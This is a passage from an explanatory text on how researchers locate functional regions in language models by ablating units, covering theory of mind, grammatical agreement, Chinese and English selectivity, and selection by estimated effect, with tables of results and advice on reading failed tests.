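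The researchers set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the 1% with the lowest activation and 15 random sets. Across the tests, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the others. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones.

Removing the mathematics units lowered accuracy on all three sets of theory-of-mind questions more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Comparing the theory-of-mind units only with random units would not have revealed this.

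The small number of stories may be part of the reason. With ten of each kind, about 1% of units would reach a t-value of 2.55 by chance, even if no unit truly distinguished beliefs from photographs. The method always selects the top 1% of units, so it returns a region whether or not one exists. The arithmetic contrast was also narrow, since it used only addition and subtraction.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 20 models using a much larger collection of 1,400 texts, with 100 in each condition. Their contrasts covered false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind questions by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model. Removing the least responsive units, as a control, lowered it about three quarters as much, a difference of only 0.06.

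The extra damage came mainly from switching off the regions chosen with false beliefs and economic games. This also hurt entity tracking, such as remembering which box contains an apple, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. The units may therefore help the model keep track of who or what is where, which many false-belief stories require.

### How large a region to remove

The outcome can also depend on the percentage of units removed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units involved in 67 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between a subject and its verb. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to select the units with the strongest contrast, and the other half to test how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a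 higher probability once those units were removed.

The table shows the average number of percentage points lost across seven models:

| Units removed | Method | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Removing 5% of the units lowers accuracy the most, but most of that loss doesn't depend on which units are removed. A study that tested only this size, without comparing against random units, would have reported a large effect and drawn the wrong conclusion. The smaller sets give much better evidence that the selection matters.

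The result for average ablation is less reassuring, because the gap between selected and random units is only about a third as large as when units are set to zero. In five of the seven models, the average activation was so close to zero that the two methods gave very similar results for the selected units, so the check is informative mainly for the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. It is also unclear from the description whether each unit was set to its own average or to one shared by all of them.

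The averages combine very different results from individual models. Removing the top 1% lowered scores by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop shrinks from 7.61 points to 3.93.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked for outliers. They divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and selected the units with the strongest contrast between them, then repeated this with other sentences. The two selections shared about 1% of their units, as expected by chance, whereas selections made with the real contrasts shared 63% to 95%. Outliers therefore don't dominate every ranking, although some could still be among the units selected for grammar.

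However, ablation did not cause larger drops for phenomena whose units were selected more consistently across the two halves of the data. The ablations also compared each set only with random units, so they can't show whether the units for one phenomenon matter less for the others.

### Chinese and English

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) looked for a double dissociation between languages in 17 models. The researchers ranked MLP units by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each unit affects the model's predictions. They then set the top Chinese units and the top English units to zero in turn, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each language.

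A region's selectivity is the damage to its own language minus the damage to the other one. For Chinese, it was clearly above zero in all 17 models. For English, it was clearly above zero in only five, so a full double dissociation held in just those five. Here are three of the models:

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +3.7 | +6.5 |
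| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +8.8 | −4.2 | +4.6 |

Wu and colleagues report that the sum was clearly positive in all 17 models. They take this as evidence that removing a language's units hurts that language more, even where the English result alone is unclear. Unlike the separate results, the sum would not change if Chinese lost the same extra amount in every ablation, because this would raise one selectivity and lower the other equally.

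But the sum can also be positive without any language-specific units. Suppose that Chinese always suffers three times as much as English, and that the "Chinese" units are simply more important to the model in general:

| Units switched off | Damage to Chinese | Damage to English | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chinese" units | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| "English" units | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The sum is +4, although neither set is specific to a language. Requiring a full double dissociation would avoid this problem, because removing the "English" units would then have to hurt English more than Chinese. Choosing sets that do equal damage overall would also avoid it.

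The result also depended on how the researchers ranked the units. In nine models, they also ranked units by how much more active each unit was in one language than in the other. With this ranking, Chinese selectivity was clear in seven of the nine models, and English selectivity was also clear in seven. The test used only 12 sentences per language, so it may also have missed some real but small effects.

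English was also the exception in *LangFIR* (2026), which removed two learned features per language at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For most languages, this made predictions substantially worse in that language only, but removing the English features had almost no effect in most layers. One possible reason is that the model's English features are entangled with general concepts, which would leave no separate English region to remove.

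### Selecting units by their estimated effect

The clearest evidence for separate regions comes from a study that selected units by their effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". A unit's score is

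(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the unit pushes the model towards the original answer. A unit that responds very differently to the two problems still scores zero if the answer doesn't depend on it.

The researchers then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of units for one task with those from the alternative problems, and tested the model on the other tasks:

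| Units selected for | Points lost on other tasks of the same kind | Points lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the units to zero or to their average gave similar results. Tasks of other kinds make a demanding comparison, because every set contains units that matter for some task. Models without their language units made grammatical errors but could largely still reason, whereas models without the 1% of units selected by the contrast method produced nonsense.

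Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, so the regions might partly reflect subject matter. Results from GPT-2 are some evidence against this. It can represent social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and its units separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

### What a failed test means

A region can fail because the researchers selected the wrong units, because the ablation was unsuitable, or because the network has no region for that job. The pattern of the failure gives some clues:

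| Result | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New texts select mostly different units | Selection | Use more texts, of more kinds |
| The region and random units both do heavy damage | Ablation | Remove fewer units, or borrow activations from similar inputs |
| Removing the region has no effect | Selection, or other units can do the job | Remove likely substitutes too, or test whether the region is sufficient |
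| Another task suffers just as much | Shared units, or the wrong name | Leave out the shared units, and test what the tasks have in common |
| Several selections and ablations all fail | The idea of the region | Try a narrower job or a different division of jobs |

The theory-of-mind regions in the study by Jamaa and colleagues seem to have failed at least partly because of how their units were selected, since units selected by their estimated effect passed a similar test for social reasoning in a later study. But that study also used mostly larger models, different tasks, MLP units and a gentler ablation. Isolating the effect of selection would require applying both ranking methods to the same units in the same model, with everything else fixed. Wu and colleagues came close when they changed only the ranking of the Chinese and English units.

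One can check the ablation by keeping the same units and changing only how they are switched off. If the damage disappears when the units are set to their averages instead of zero, the zeros probably caused it. If neither method has an effect, the network may have substitutes for those units, as with units A and D in the earlier pet-shop example. It also helps to run the whole procedure on a job for which a region has already passed in the same model. If that region now fails, the procedure is probably too weak to find the new one.

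Concluding that a region doesn't exist takes the most evidence, and the conclusion can depend on what counts as a region. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that no unit ranked in the top 1% for all 67 grammatical phenomena, and that phenomena within some categories, such as quantifiers, shared few units. Different kinds of agreement did share many units. A single "grammar region" therefore describes these results poorly, and an "agreement region" describes them better.

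Hanna and colleagues compared the smallest sets of connections that preserved at least 85% of a model's performance on each task. The median IoU (shared connections divided by all connections in either set) was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming plurals, and 0.11 when a language task was paired with a reasoning or knowledge task. Judged by overlap, there was no single language region. But the connections for one language task did better on other language tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the sets for language tasks had something in common that IoU didn't measure.
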